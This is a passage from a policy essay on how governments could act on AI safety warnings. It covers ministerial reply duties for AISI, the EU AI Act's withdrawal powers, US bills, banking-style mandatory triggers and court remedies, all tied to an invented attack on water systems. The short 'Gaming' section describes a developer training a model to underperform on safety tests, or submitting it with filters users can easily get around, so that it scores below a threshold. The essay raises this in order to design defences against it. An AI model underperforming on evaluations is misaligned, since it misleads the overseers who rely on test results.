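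The promised record would not have included Kirkham's recommendations in the Lakanal letter, because she was holding inquests rather than a public inquiry. Coroners' reports stay on the judiciary's website, and the Chief Coroner's list names organisations that never reply, so Pickles, who did reply, would not have been on it. The IAPDC, the panel that advises ministers on deaths in custody, is still pressing for something stronger. Its *More must be done to ensure Prevention of Future Death reports live* announced a report on coroners' letters called "More than a paper exercise".

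### What a duty for AI warnings would need

A British statute for AI could borrow the best parts of these schemes. It would need roughly the following:

1. AISI can issue a formal warning without a minister's permission. This needs a statute because AISI sits inside a department. A named deputy can sign if the director's post is empty, so that a vacancy can't switch off the duty.
2. It issues one only when its estimate of expected harm passes a published level. The health department's 803 coroners' reports suggest what happens when there are too many.
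3. The warning gives the finding, the estimated risk, how uncertain the estimate is, and at least one thing the recipient could do.
4. It goes to one secretary of state, who has to answer for the whole government even if other departments do the work.
5. The reply is due in 30 days. For an urgent warning it is due in seven, and the prime minister decides.
6. The reply accepts the warning, accepts part of it or refuses it, with a date for each step and reasons for each refusal. "Under review" counts as a refusal unless it comes with a date for the decision.
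7. AISI has 14 days to grade the reply, including whether the dates are soon enough. If it objects, the minister has 14 more days to sign a final decision.
8. The warning stays on a list of open cases until AISI confirms that the promised steps have happened. If a reply is late, AISI tells Parliament the next day.

The EU's scientific panel can already send formal alerts about dangerous models to the AI Office, so the first element has a precedent in AI law. The seventh and eighth elements do the most to fix what went wrong after the Lakanal House fire.

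The nuclear statute sensibly exempts classified material from publication but not from the reports to Congress. In Britain, AISI could send the full exchange to the Intelligence and Security Committee and publish only the dates of the warning and the reply, and whether the case was still open. Ministers would be tempted to classify embarrassing letters as well as dangerous ones, so someone else, perhaps the National Cyber Security Centre, should decide what to withhold.

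In the water-system case, suppose AISI's letter arrives on 10 March and the minister has until 9 April to reply. The earlier figures support accepting the warning and suspending sales. The minister could instead accept in part, by leaving the model on sale and ordering water companies to check their control systems by June, or refuse and explain why the true risk is below the break-even point of 0.8%. If AISI thought the explanation poor, it would object by 23 April and receive a final decision by 7 May, about four months before the attack. If the minister didn't reply, the committee would know on 10 April.

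The procedure doesn't guarantee that September passes without an attack, but it is cheap. If answering one warning properly costs £100,000 in officials' time, and acting on it is worth a net £60 million (the £100 million saving less the £40 million cost), the duty needs to raise the chance that the minister acts by only about one in 600 to pay for itself.

### Whether replies become a formality

Officials may learn to write replies that satisfy the law but change nothing. Hill Dickinson worries that responses to coroners risk being "performative", and that each report gets less attention as the number grows. Lakanal House and the FAA's letters about "evaluating" problems both support this concern. An empty reply may even do harm if it lets everyone believe that somebody is dealing with the problem.

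Requiring dates and grading the answers would make empty replies harder to write but wouldn't prevent them. The NTSB grades replies publicly, yet 186 of its recommendations to the Department of Transportation were still unresolved with a failing grade at the end of 2025. An agency that has decided a rule is too expensive can accept a bad grade for decades. The nuclear board's second round is stricter, but the Secretary of Energy can still refuse at the end.

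A duty to reply works best on recipients who haven't made up their minds, or who never saw the letter because an official didn't pass it on. Those are common failures. If a minister has firmly decided to do nothing, the duty mainly produces a signed, dated refusal that gives a reason. MPs could test that reason in May, while the model was still on sale and the water companies still had time to check their systems.

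## Legal powers to restrict or halt a model

A duty to reply doesn't let anyone take a model off the market. The minister in the water-system case could accept AISI's warning and promise in writing to suspend sales, but no British AI law provides for a suspension, so the developer could refuse. The European Union already has a legal power to withdraw a model, and politicians in London and Washington have proposed several more. These powers differ in who can act on a bad finding and how much they have to prove first, but differ much less in whether anyone has to act.

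### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to do harm across the European market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. In the wording that the EU adopted in 2024, the main enforcement articles work like this:

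- Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert has to give the facts and the panel's reasons.
- Article 91 lets the Commission ask the developer for documents and information.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, or appoint experts to do it, if the documents aren't enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access to the model, including the source code.
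- Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before it asks for a risk to be reduced, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern".
- Article 101 lets the Commission fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 describes these measures as requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined under Article 101. The maximum fine for a company with annual sales of €20 billion is €600 million. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

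The Commission can ask for a model's withdrawal where this is "necessary and appropriate". It doesn't have to prove that a disaster is likely, so a well-supported 2% chance of a grave attack could plausibly be enough.

An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, however. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter. The AI Office must tell the European AI Board, a group of national representatives, about any measure that follows. Article 90 doesn't require the Office to explain a decision to take no measure, and it sets no deadline for deciding. Evaluations, withdrawals and fines are also optional. If the panel had sent an alert about the water-system model in March, the Commission could have taken no action without breaching any of these articles, though a court might have found a duty to act elsewhere in EU law.

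The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Four months is too short a time to judge how the Commission will use them, partly because it must give a developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before imposing a fine.

### The Commons committee's proposals

Britain has no equivalent to Article 93. *Guardrails for growth*, the November report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Four concern what the government can find out. It has no legal right to examine models, no independent check on developers' safety claims, no evidence of safety before release and no compulsory incident reports. Another three concern control over training and internal use, releases in general, and irreversible releases. The last three are a lack of definitions of acceptable risk, inadequate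 liability and redress, and weak protection for whistleblowers.

The committee proposes a regulator, separate from AISI, with power to pause training and stop releases. AISI's staff could then keep working with developers as researchers while the regulator made the unwelcome decisions. This might protect some of the goodwill that ministers worry about losing, although developers would know that AISI's findings went to the regulator. It would also add another office between the tester and the decision, where a warning could be delayed.

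A British stop order would mostly affect sales in Britain. Since most leading developers are abroad, a power to pause training would be most clearly useful against work done in Britain, such as Google DeepMind's in London.

Alongside new powers, the committee suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It wants the government to explain how all of these would fit together.

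By convention, the government has two months to answer a select committee, which gives it until 18 January 2027. Ministers rejected a "kill switch" in September, which suggests they have little enthusiasm for such powers.

If ministers accepted the proposal, Parliament would have to settle who is accountable for which decisions. The committee wants the government to decide what risk is acceptable, but an independent regulator would decide whether a particular model was too dangerous. MPs could reasonably question the minister about the general threshold and the head of the regulator about the model. Unless their responsibilities were clearly divided, each could refer MPs to the other.

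### The bills in Congress

Supporters of federal legislation mostly want officials, rather than companies, to decide what is safe enough. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked Senate leaders to mandate government-set standards and independent audits. They argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. The same week, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

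There were three serious bills by early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Anthropic had also circulated its own draft, which leaked in October.

#### The FRONTIER Act

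Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows in some detail who would have had to prove what under that version:

1. The very largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years, hire a private verifier licensed by the government.
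2. If the verifier determines that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
3. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
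4. The developer may ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and may then go to a federal court in Washington.

Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation for each day it continued, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers a "foreseeable, material risk" that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. So the secretary would have to show that the risk was real and present, which is easier than showing that an attack would probably happen. It would be hard to say in advance whether a risk of 2% a year is "material", but the wording could include it.

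The developer's best defence in the water-system case might be another part of the definition. A model's help with making or using a cyber weapon counts only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". If a rival's downloadable model gave attackers the same help, the developer could argue that its own model fell outside the definition.

The July version would also have made this procedure the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have limited the informal pressure the White House used over the summer, at least when officials cited such a risk.

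Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would do the assessments, as under the FRONTIER Act.

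A licence keeps a model off the market until an official approves it, whereas an emergency power leaves it on sale until an official acts against it. Licensing therefore gives the developer a strong reason to press a slow official for a decision. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, that would be an improvement, because an official would have to sign for each decision.

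#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Maloy is a Republican, so the act is the only one of the three bills with support from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

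Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest bill. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

The draft would also let the American evaluation body limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a given level of human oversight. This would make the body a regulator as well as an evaluator, because it could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which is close to what worried de Zoete and Burnikell in their letter to Burnham.

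The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months. If Congress passed the bill this month, they would take effect in June 2028.

#### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would decide whether to block a model. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

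Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A list that mentions only the downsides of acting favours the developer, even though a sensible judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since the department's case would be about the model's danger. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it might make dangerous models harder to block than they are now.

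Anthropic has a respectable reason for wanting a judge, because the federal government has treated it as an adversary and it has reason to worry that an official would use a safety power to settle a quarrel. Hashim accepts that this explains the draft but thinks the draft puts the company's protection ahead of the public's. He does think its provisions on security, containment failures and automated research are better than those in the July FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

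| Law or proposal | Who can block a model | What comes first | Does anyone have to block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A judgement that withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Secretary of Commerce | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which the secretary must defend if challenged | No |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by withholding approval | The developer must get approval | A new model stays off the market without approval |
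| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The Secretary of Commerce | A judgement that the model is unacceptably dangerous | No |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court | The Commerce Department must persuade the judge | No; the department chooses whether to petition |

### California and New York

American states have mostly limited themselves to requiring reports from developers. California nearly went further in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

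Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office must review developers' reports and publish an anonymised summary each year, but the law doesn't require it to act on any particular report.

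New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A report doesn't oblige the office to act against the model.

Congress may copy this arrangement. Under the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce "shall review" every report from a developer and "may review" reports from the public. From 2028, the under secretary would send Congress an annual summary without names. An official who read an alarming report carefully but did nothing about it would have met the duty to review. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* adds that the bill created this important post in a single line of its definitions and left many of the office's duties to its own discretion.

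State laws have nevertheless influenced the debate over federal legislation. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework yet proposed, but one that would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws. That objection does not apply to the three December bills.

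### Objections to a power to stop

Opponents of these powers worry first about mistaken suspensions. In the earlier invented example, the test flagged 116 models, of which only 18 were dangerous. If suspending a dangerous model saves £100 million and suspending any model costs £40 million, suspending all 116 would cost about £4.6 billion and save £1.8 billion. On these figures, a regulator that halted every model after one bad test would do more harm than good.

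Now suppose that the regulator suspends a model only after it also fails a second test with unrelated errors. About 26 models fail both tests, of which 16 are dangerous. Suspending them costs about £1 billion and saves £1.6 billion. This supports retesting a model before withdrawing it, but gives little reason to deny the regulator the power to do so. The calculation assumes that the second test is finished before attackers use the model.

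Delay is a larger problem for licences than for emergency powers, since a licence also holds up safe models. A licence also keeps new models from people who would use them to defend their own systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a compulsory check before release is binding only to the extent that the American testing body has the people and tools to keep up. It also argues that, because there are roughly five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That seems right for now, although the American body would need much more money.

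Private assessors may also be captured, meaning that they come to serve the industry they are supposed to check. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The July FRONTIER Act offered some protection by requiring verifiers to have a licence, barring developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result, and asking Congress's audit office to report each year on verifiers' independence. But developers would still choose their verifiers, and might not often rehire strict ones. Government evaluators don't have this incentive to be lenient, though those who spend years inside a company may come to share its views.

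Another objection is that halting a model would hurt the country in its competition with China. The sponsors of the July bill plainly anticipated this. In the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan promises to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive", and another sponsor stresses that the bill covers only a handful of companies. A 90-day order against one model would have little effect on a country's position, since its other developers could carry on. The objection is stronger when a foreign model of similar ability is free to download. Attackers and customers can then switch to it, so a halt prevents less harm and costs the developer more.

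Officials could also misuse the power against companies they dislike. Requiring a written finding, a time limit and a hearing makes this harder. Anyone who fears political interference has reason to prefer a statute with these safeguards to the present American arrangement, which relies on informal pressure and unpublished rules.

### The minister who has the power and doesn't use it

Suppose Parliament had passed the July FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure before the water-system case, giving the minister the secretary's role. AISI's letter still arrives on 10 March.

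A minister who wanted to restrict or halt a model would have to make a preliminary determination, usually give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, and then issue a provisional order. An order issued on 9 April would lapse on 24 May. The minister would then need a written finding to issue a final order, which would lapse on 22 August, and a fresh finding to keep the model off the market in September. The developer could make the minister defend the decision at each stage, and Parliament would receive a copy of every order.

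A minister who chose not to act would not have to write anything, notify anyone, attend a hearing or send an order to Parliament. The safeguards that protect developers from hasty officials apply only when a minister acts, so they make inaction easier and less visible.

A licence would only partly help. An official would have had to approve the water-system model before its release, and MPs could ask about that decision. But the model was already on sale when the testers wrote in March. It would stay on sale if nobody acted, unless the approval expired or new evidence forced the official to review it.

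Having the power would still remove one of the minister's excuses. After September, the minister could no longer say that the law gave them no way to stop the model, and MPs who found the letter could ask why they had not stopped it. But the developer would gain an excuse, because it could say that the minister had the results and the power to act on them, and chose to let sales continue.

Parliament could deal with much of this by requiring the minister to answer each formal warning within, say, 14 days, either by issuing an order or by signing a refusal that gives reasons. Parliament would receive the refusals as well as the orders. The minister would still have the discretion to leave the model on sale.

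## Rules that require action once a threshold is crossed

A trigger removes most of that discretion. It is a threshold set in advance, and a specified action is required once a model crosses it. People therefore argue about how much risk is too much before they know which company or minister the answer will embarrass. Afterwards, all that matters is whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the responsible person took the required step by the deadline. A minister who missed the deadline has broken the law, and nobody has to prove that the harm was foreseeable or the inaction unreasonable.

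American bank regulators have worked under triggers like this for 35 years, with mixed results.

### The 1991 banking law

In the 1980s, American regulators let hundreds of savings banks stay open after they had lost all their capital (what a bank owns minus what it owes). The regulators hoped the banks would recover, and closing them would have meant admitting the losses. But the owners of a bank with no capital have a strong incentive to gamble, because they keep any winnings while the deposit insurer pays for the losses. The clean-up eventually cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

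Congress responded in December 1991 with a procedure called prompt corrective action. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* sets out the procedure, which sorts banks into five categories by how much capital they have. Regulators choose most of the boundaries, but they can't set the lowest one below 2% of a bank's assets, measured in tangible equity (capital minus assets, such as goodwill, that a bank can't sell separately). A bank with $1 billion of assets and $18 million of tangible equity, or 1.8%, is therefore in the bottom category.

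| Category | What the bank must do | What the regulator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Well or adequately capitalised | Pay no dividend that would leave it undercapitalised | Nothing extra |
| Undercapitalised | Submit a plan to rebuild its capital, generally within 45 days; get approval before growing, opening branches or buying companies | Monitor the bank closely and decide on the plan, generally within 60 days |
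| Significantly undercapitalised, or undercapitalised without an acceptable plan | Get written approval before paying senior executives bonuses or raises | Take at least one step from a list that includes making the bank sell shares, merge, shrink or dismiss directors |
| Critically undercapitalised | Stop payments on its lowest-ranking debt after 60 days; get approval for unusual transactions | Within 90 days, appoint a receiver to take over the bank, or document why another step would be better |

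At the last step, the regulator can choose an alternative to a receiver only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees and the regulator gives its reasons in writing. The decision lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. If the bank is still in the bottom category about a year after entering it, a receiver must take over unless the bank is solvent, is profitable or becoming so, and meets other tests of recovery. For this exception, the heads of the regulator and the FDIC must also certify that they don't expect the bank to fail.

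The July FRONTIER Act would require paperwork from an official who wants to act, whereas the banking law requires it from one who wants to wait.

### Compulsory reviews of the regulator

A companion rule requires a review of the regulator's own conduct when a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million. Within six months, the regulator's inspector general, an internal watchdog, must explain in a report why the loss happened and examine how the regulator supervised the bank, including how it applied the ladder of steps. The regulator must release the report to anyone who requests it, with very little removed.

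This is also a trigger, and its threshold is the size of the loss. No one has to request a review, and a regulator can't prevent one. Congress has adjusted the threshold to keep the work manageable. It was $200 million in 2010 and 2011, when many banks were failing after the financial crisis, and it can rise to $75 million for a year if an inspector general expects more than 30 qualifying failures.

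### Whether the ladder worked

After that crisis, Congress told its audit office, GAO, to study the ladder, according to CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework*. GAO reported in 2011 that every bank that entered the ladder because it was short of capital and then failed still cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never entered the ladder.

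That comparison leaves out banks that raised capital to stay above the law's thresholds or to get back above them, and those are probably the law's main successes. Still, GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) concludes that the law has not met its goal of preventing widespread losses. The main reason is that capital is a late signal. A bank usually records a loss well after the bad decision that caused it, so a bank whose books show 2% capital may have none left.

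Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, never reached the first step. At the end of 2022 its parent company's main capital ratio was 12%, above the average for banks of its size. Ten weeks later, customers asked to withdraw $42 billion in one day and another $100 billion the next, and California closed the bank.

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Because it had labelled most of them as investments it would hold until they matured, accounting rules let it leave their falling prices out of its capital. The Federal Reserve inspector general's compulsory *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that losses on the bonds labelled this way grew from $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion during 2022, and that the bank had $15.5 billion of capital. Subtracting the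 losses from that capital, ignoring tax, leaves $0.3 billion, or about 0.1% of the bank's assets.

A measure that counted all of Silicon Valley Bank's investment losses might have triggered action in time. By the end of September 2022, the bank's recorded and unrecorded losses together came to 110% of its capital. A rule based on that measure would have required regulators to appoint a receiver, or explain in writing why they had not, by 29 December, ten weeks before the run. The rule would probably also have applied to some banks that survived, since analysts at the Federal Reserve, Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, had found large losses of this kind at many banks.

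### What the supervisors knew

The Fed's examiners had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses. The inspector general's report describes two years in which they kept preparing to do something about them:

- In February 2021, examiners told the bank that they were pursuing an enforcement action over its management of technology risks. After discussions with the Fed's board and the state regulator, they decided to monitor progress instead.
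- In late 2021, a new team found basic flaws in the bank's planning for a rush of withdrawals and proposed a lower rating. Officials put off the ratings for six months to gather more evidence, partly because the previous team had rated the bank well only four months before.
- In June 2022, the Fed's surveillance analysts put the parent company on a watch list. The examiners didn't shift their attention to the bond losses.
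- In August 2022, the Fed finally lowered the bank's overall rating and planned an agreement that would commit its directors to fixing the problems.
- In February 2023, staff used the bank as an example in a presentation to the Fed's governors about the dangers of rising rates. The agreement was still unfinished when the bank failed on 10 March.

No deadline forced the supervisors to decide. The capital rules did set deadlines, but they were never triggered. Most of these delays had reasons that seemed reasonable, such as collecting more evidence before downgrading a large bank. According to GAO, the Fed's internal guidance listed ten factors for examiners to weigh before taking stronger action. One was the number of unresolved concerns about a bank, but the guidance didn't specify how many were too many. Silicon Valley Bank had three times as many unresolved concerns as the average bank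 in its group.

Fed officials told GAO that they had designed the guidance this way to leave room for judgement. The case for judgement is good when risks are new, but bank regulators have a poor record of using optional powers. A separate part of the same banking law lets them act on bad management and other problems besides capital. The FDIC had used it to step up its response only three times since January 2018, and the Fed not at all. Congress also told the Fed in 2010 to write early-warning rules for large banking companies, based on more than capital levels. The Fed proposed rules in 2012 but never finished them.

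Since 2011, GAO has recommended triggers based on other signs of trouble, such as bad management and heavy exposure to interest rates. The FDIC objected that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one, but it thought such triggers would cost little and would help banks avoid the mistakes of 2023. GAO reports that Congress had not acted as of February 2026.

The reviews agree that supervisors were too slow, but disagree about why. The Fed's own staff wrote the first review in under seven weeks, and the Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged that longer work might reach different conclusions. That review partly blamed the Fed's light-touch approach to regulation, according to KQED's *Fed Takes Partial Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Collapse* (2023). The inspector general also listed the looser framework that followed a 2018 law among the reasons supervision hadn't kept up with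 Silicon Valley Bank's growth.

A new review by the consulting firm Starling rejects that explanation. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports the initial findings, which Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, announced in September. The review found that staff "knew, or should have known" about Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses by March 2022, but examiners felt personally safer doing nothing than risking a mistake, and it was unclear who could decide. Examination teams must now send the Fed's supervision leaders a monthly report of any matter where they were unsure whether to act.

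The finding about examiners' fears is plausible and fits the delays that the inspector general described. The finding that clears deregulation deserves more caution. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, the former Fed official who led the deregulation. Bowman had voted for the deregulation. The Fed has not released the full report, and Starling can't share it without its client's permission. By contrast, the law set the subject and deadline of the inspector general's review, which came out four and a half months after the formal notice of the loss.

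Even so, that review had few consequences for anyone. Its recommendations concern training, planning and guidance, and the Fed agreed with all of them.

### If-then thresholds for AI

AI companies have set themselves rules called if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic published the first full set in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. A typical threshold is a model's ability to give someone with basic scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon. A model that reaches this threshold needs stronger protection against theft and misuse.

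At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such thresholds and would not develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and several companies had not published theirs by the deadline, which was the next summit, in February 2025.

The thresholds have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies added safeguards because they were unsure of the risk. Fed officials in 2021 had responded to doubt by waiting.

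Each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite them. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Shortly before Claude Opus 4 had to meet Anthropic's security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards weren't ready. It argued that a pause by one careful company would achieve little while less careful rivals carried on.

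That is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, and it supports a law that binds rivals too. Some laws and government orders now set thresholds, but the consequences of crossing them vary widely.

| Threshold | Who sets it | Who declares it crossed | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own framework | The developer | The developer | Whatever the framework promises. California can penalise large developers that don't follow theirs, but they may change it if they publish the change and their reasons |
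| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ computing operations in training | EU law, which the Commission can update | The developer, by notifying the Commission, or the Commission itself | The developer must assess and reduce serious risks |
| Executive Order 14409: a classified score for hacking ability | Federal agencies, led by the NSA director | The NSA director | Nothing compulsory for the developer |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (not law): imminent catastrophic risk | Congress | A licensed private verifier | The verifier tells the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours; the secretary may then act |

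None of these thresholds requires an official to restrict a model. They resemble a version of the banking rules that lists the bank's duties but omits the regulator's.

### A trigger for the water-system case

A British law could copy both columns. The levels below are invented, except that 0.8% is the break-even point from the earlier calculation.

1. If a model completes half the tasks on AISI's practice water network, the developer must give AISI access within 14 days for a second test that uses different methods.
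2. If unskilled volunteers with the model then break in at least 20 percentage points more often than volunteers with only internet search, the developer has seven days to block that use for everyone except vetted defenders. The minister must order water companies to check their control systems within 60 days.
3. If AISI puts the chance of a grave attack using the model at 0.8% a year or more, the minister has 14 days to suspend sales. The minister may choose something else only by signing written reasons that the head of the National Cyber Security Centre countersigns. That decision lapses after 90 days.
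4. If an attack kills anyone, or cuts off water to more than 10,000 homes for a day, the National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, must publish a review within six months. It would establish when a model crossed each threshold, who knew, and what they did by when.

Suppose the test results behind AISI's letter of 10 March pass the first two thresholds. AISI's 2% estimate passes the third, so the minister has until 24 March to suspend sales or sign an alternative. A minister who has done neither is in breach from 25 March, and anyone with the letter can prove it from the date. An alternative signed on 24 March would lapse on 22 June, and its replacement on 20 September. If the model stayed on sale all summer, there would be at least two signed explanations by the time of the attack.

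The review shouldn't depend on proof that the attackers used AI, because attackers rarely disclose their tools and establishing whether they used AI is part of the reviewer's job. Some reviews should also take place without a disaster. The American rule requires a review of regulators only after a large loss, so it misses those who were careless but happened to avoid one. The National Audit Office could check a few alternatives to suspension each year, whether or not an attack followed.

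#### Gaming

Silicon Valley Bank's accounting label kept its losses out of the figure that the law measured, whether or not the bank intended this. A developer could similarly lower a model's test score by training it to do badly on the practice network, or by submitting it with filters that customers can easily get around. AISI would therefore have to keep its tasks secret and test with the filters off. The banking law also lets regulators treat an unsafely run bank as if its capital put it in a lower category. AISI could have a similar power to move a suspicious model up a step.

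The third threshold is the easiest to manipulate because it depends on an estimate. AISI is part of a government department, and an estimate of 0.7%, just under the threshold, would spare the minister a difficult decision. It would help to publish the estimation method in advance and to have the auditors review estimates that fall just under the threshold, and investigate if many of them come out at 0.7%.

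#### False alarms

Because many first alarms will be false, the first step should be a cheap one, such as a retest. Retesting all 116 models flagged in the earlier example, at £200,000 each, would cost about £23 million, while suspending one dangerous model is worth a net £60 million. Suspension should come only after a second test and an estimate of the risk. If the rule still calls for suspension by mistake, the minister can keep the model on sale by giving an explanation and getting a second signature.

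Officials could use that exception routinely, renewing the same two pages every 90 days. The banking law makes renewals much harder after about a year, and an AI law might need a shorter limit.

#### Outdated measures

If the hacking tasks that AI can complete alone keep doubling in length in under five months, a threshold set at four times today's level will be out of date in less than ten months, which is faster than Parliament usually passes a law. The measure could also miss a dangerous model, such as one that can talk a water company's employee into revealing a password but never scores well on a practice network. The EU's threshold has a related weakness, because it counts the computing used in training, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing.

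AISI should therefore be able to add tests and tighten thresholds itself, at least once a year, and ministers should keep a general power to act on dangers that no test covers. Loosening a threshold should require a vote in Parliament. It is riskier than tightening one because the pressure to do it will be greatest when an important model is about to cross the threshold. An old threshold should stay in force until a new one replaces it, because replacing it can take a long time, as the Fed's unfinished rules of 2012 show.

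## What courts can do when a government was warned and did not act

A trigger with a deadline would be simple for a judge to enforce. Britain, the United States and the European Union have no such trigger for AI, so anyone who sued over an ignored warning today would have to rely on general law. They could ask a court to order the government to act before harm occurs, or victims could seek compensation afterwards. Courts are reluctant to grant either, though the European Court of Human Rights has been more willing than most to hold a state responsible after people have died.

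### Orders to act in the United States

In the early 1980s, several death row prisoners in Texas and Oklahoma wrote to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about lethal injection. They argued that nobody had tested the drugs for executions, and that untrained staff would probably fail to cause the quick, painless death the states intended. They asked the agency to put warnings on the drugs and seize them from prisons. The FDA refused. An appeals court sided with the prisoners, but in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with the agency. Eight of them held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

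The majority reasoned that an agency can't pursue every violation and knows better than a judge how to spend its staff and money. An agency that does nothing also isn't using force against anyone's liberty or property, which is what courts usually protect people from. And a judge has little to examine when an agency hasn't acted. The point about force is weak for safety warnings, because people can lose their water supply or their lives when an official fails to act. Thurgood Marshall, the ninth justice, thought the presumption conflicted with the rule of law. He would have let courts review refusals while giving agencies the benefit of the doubt.

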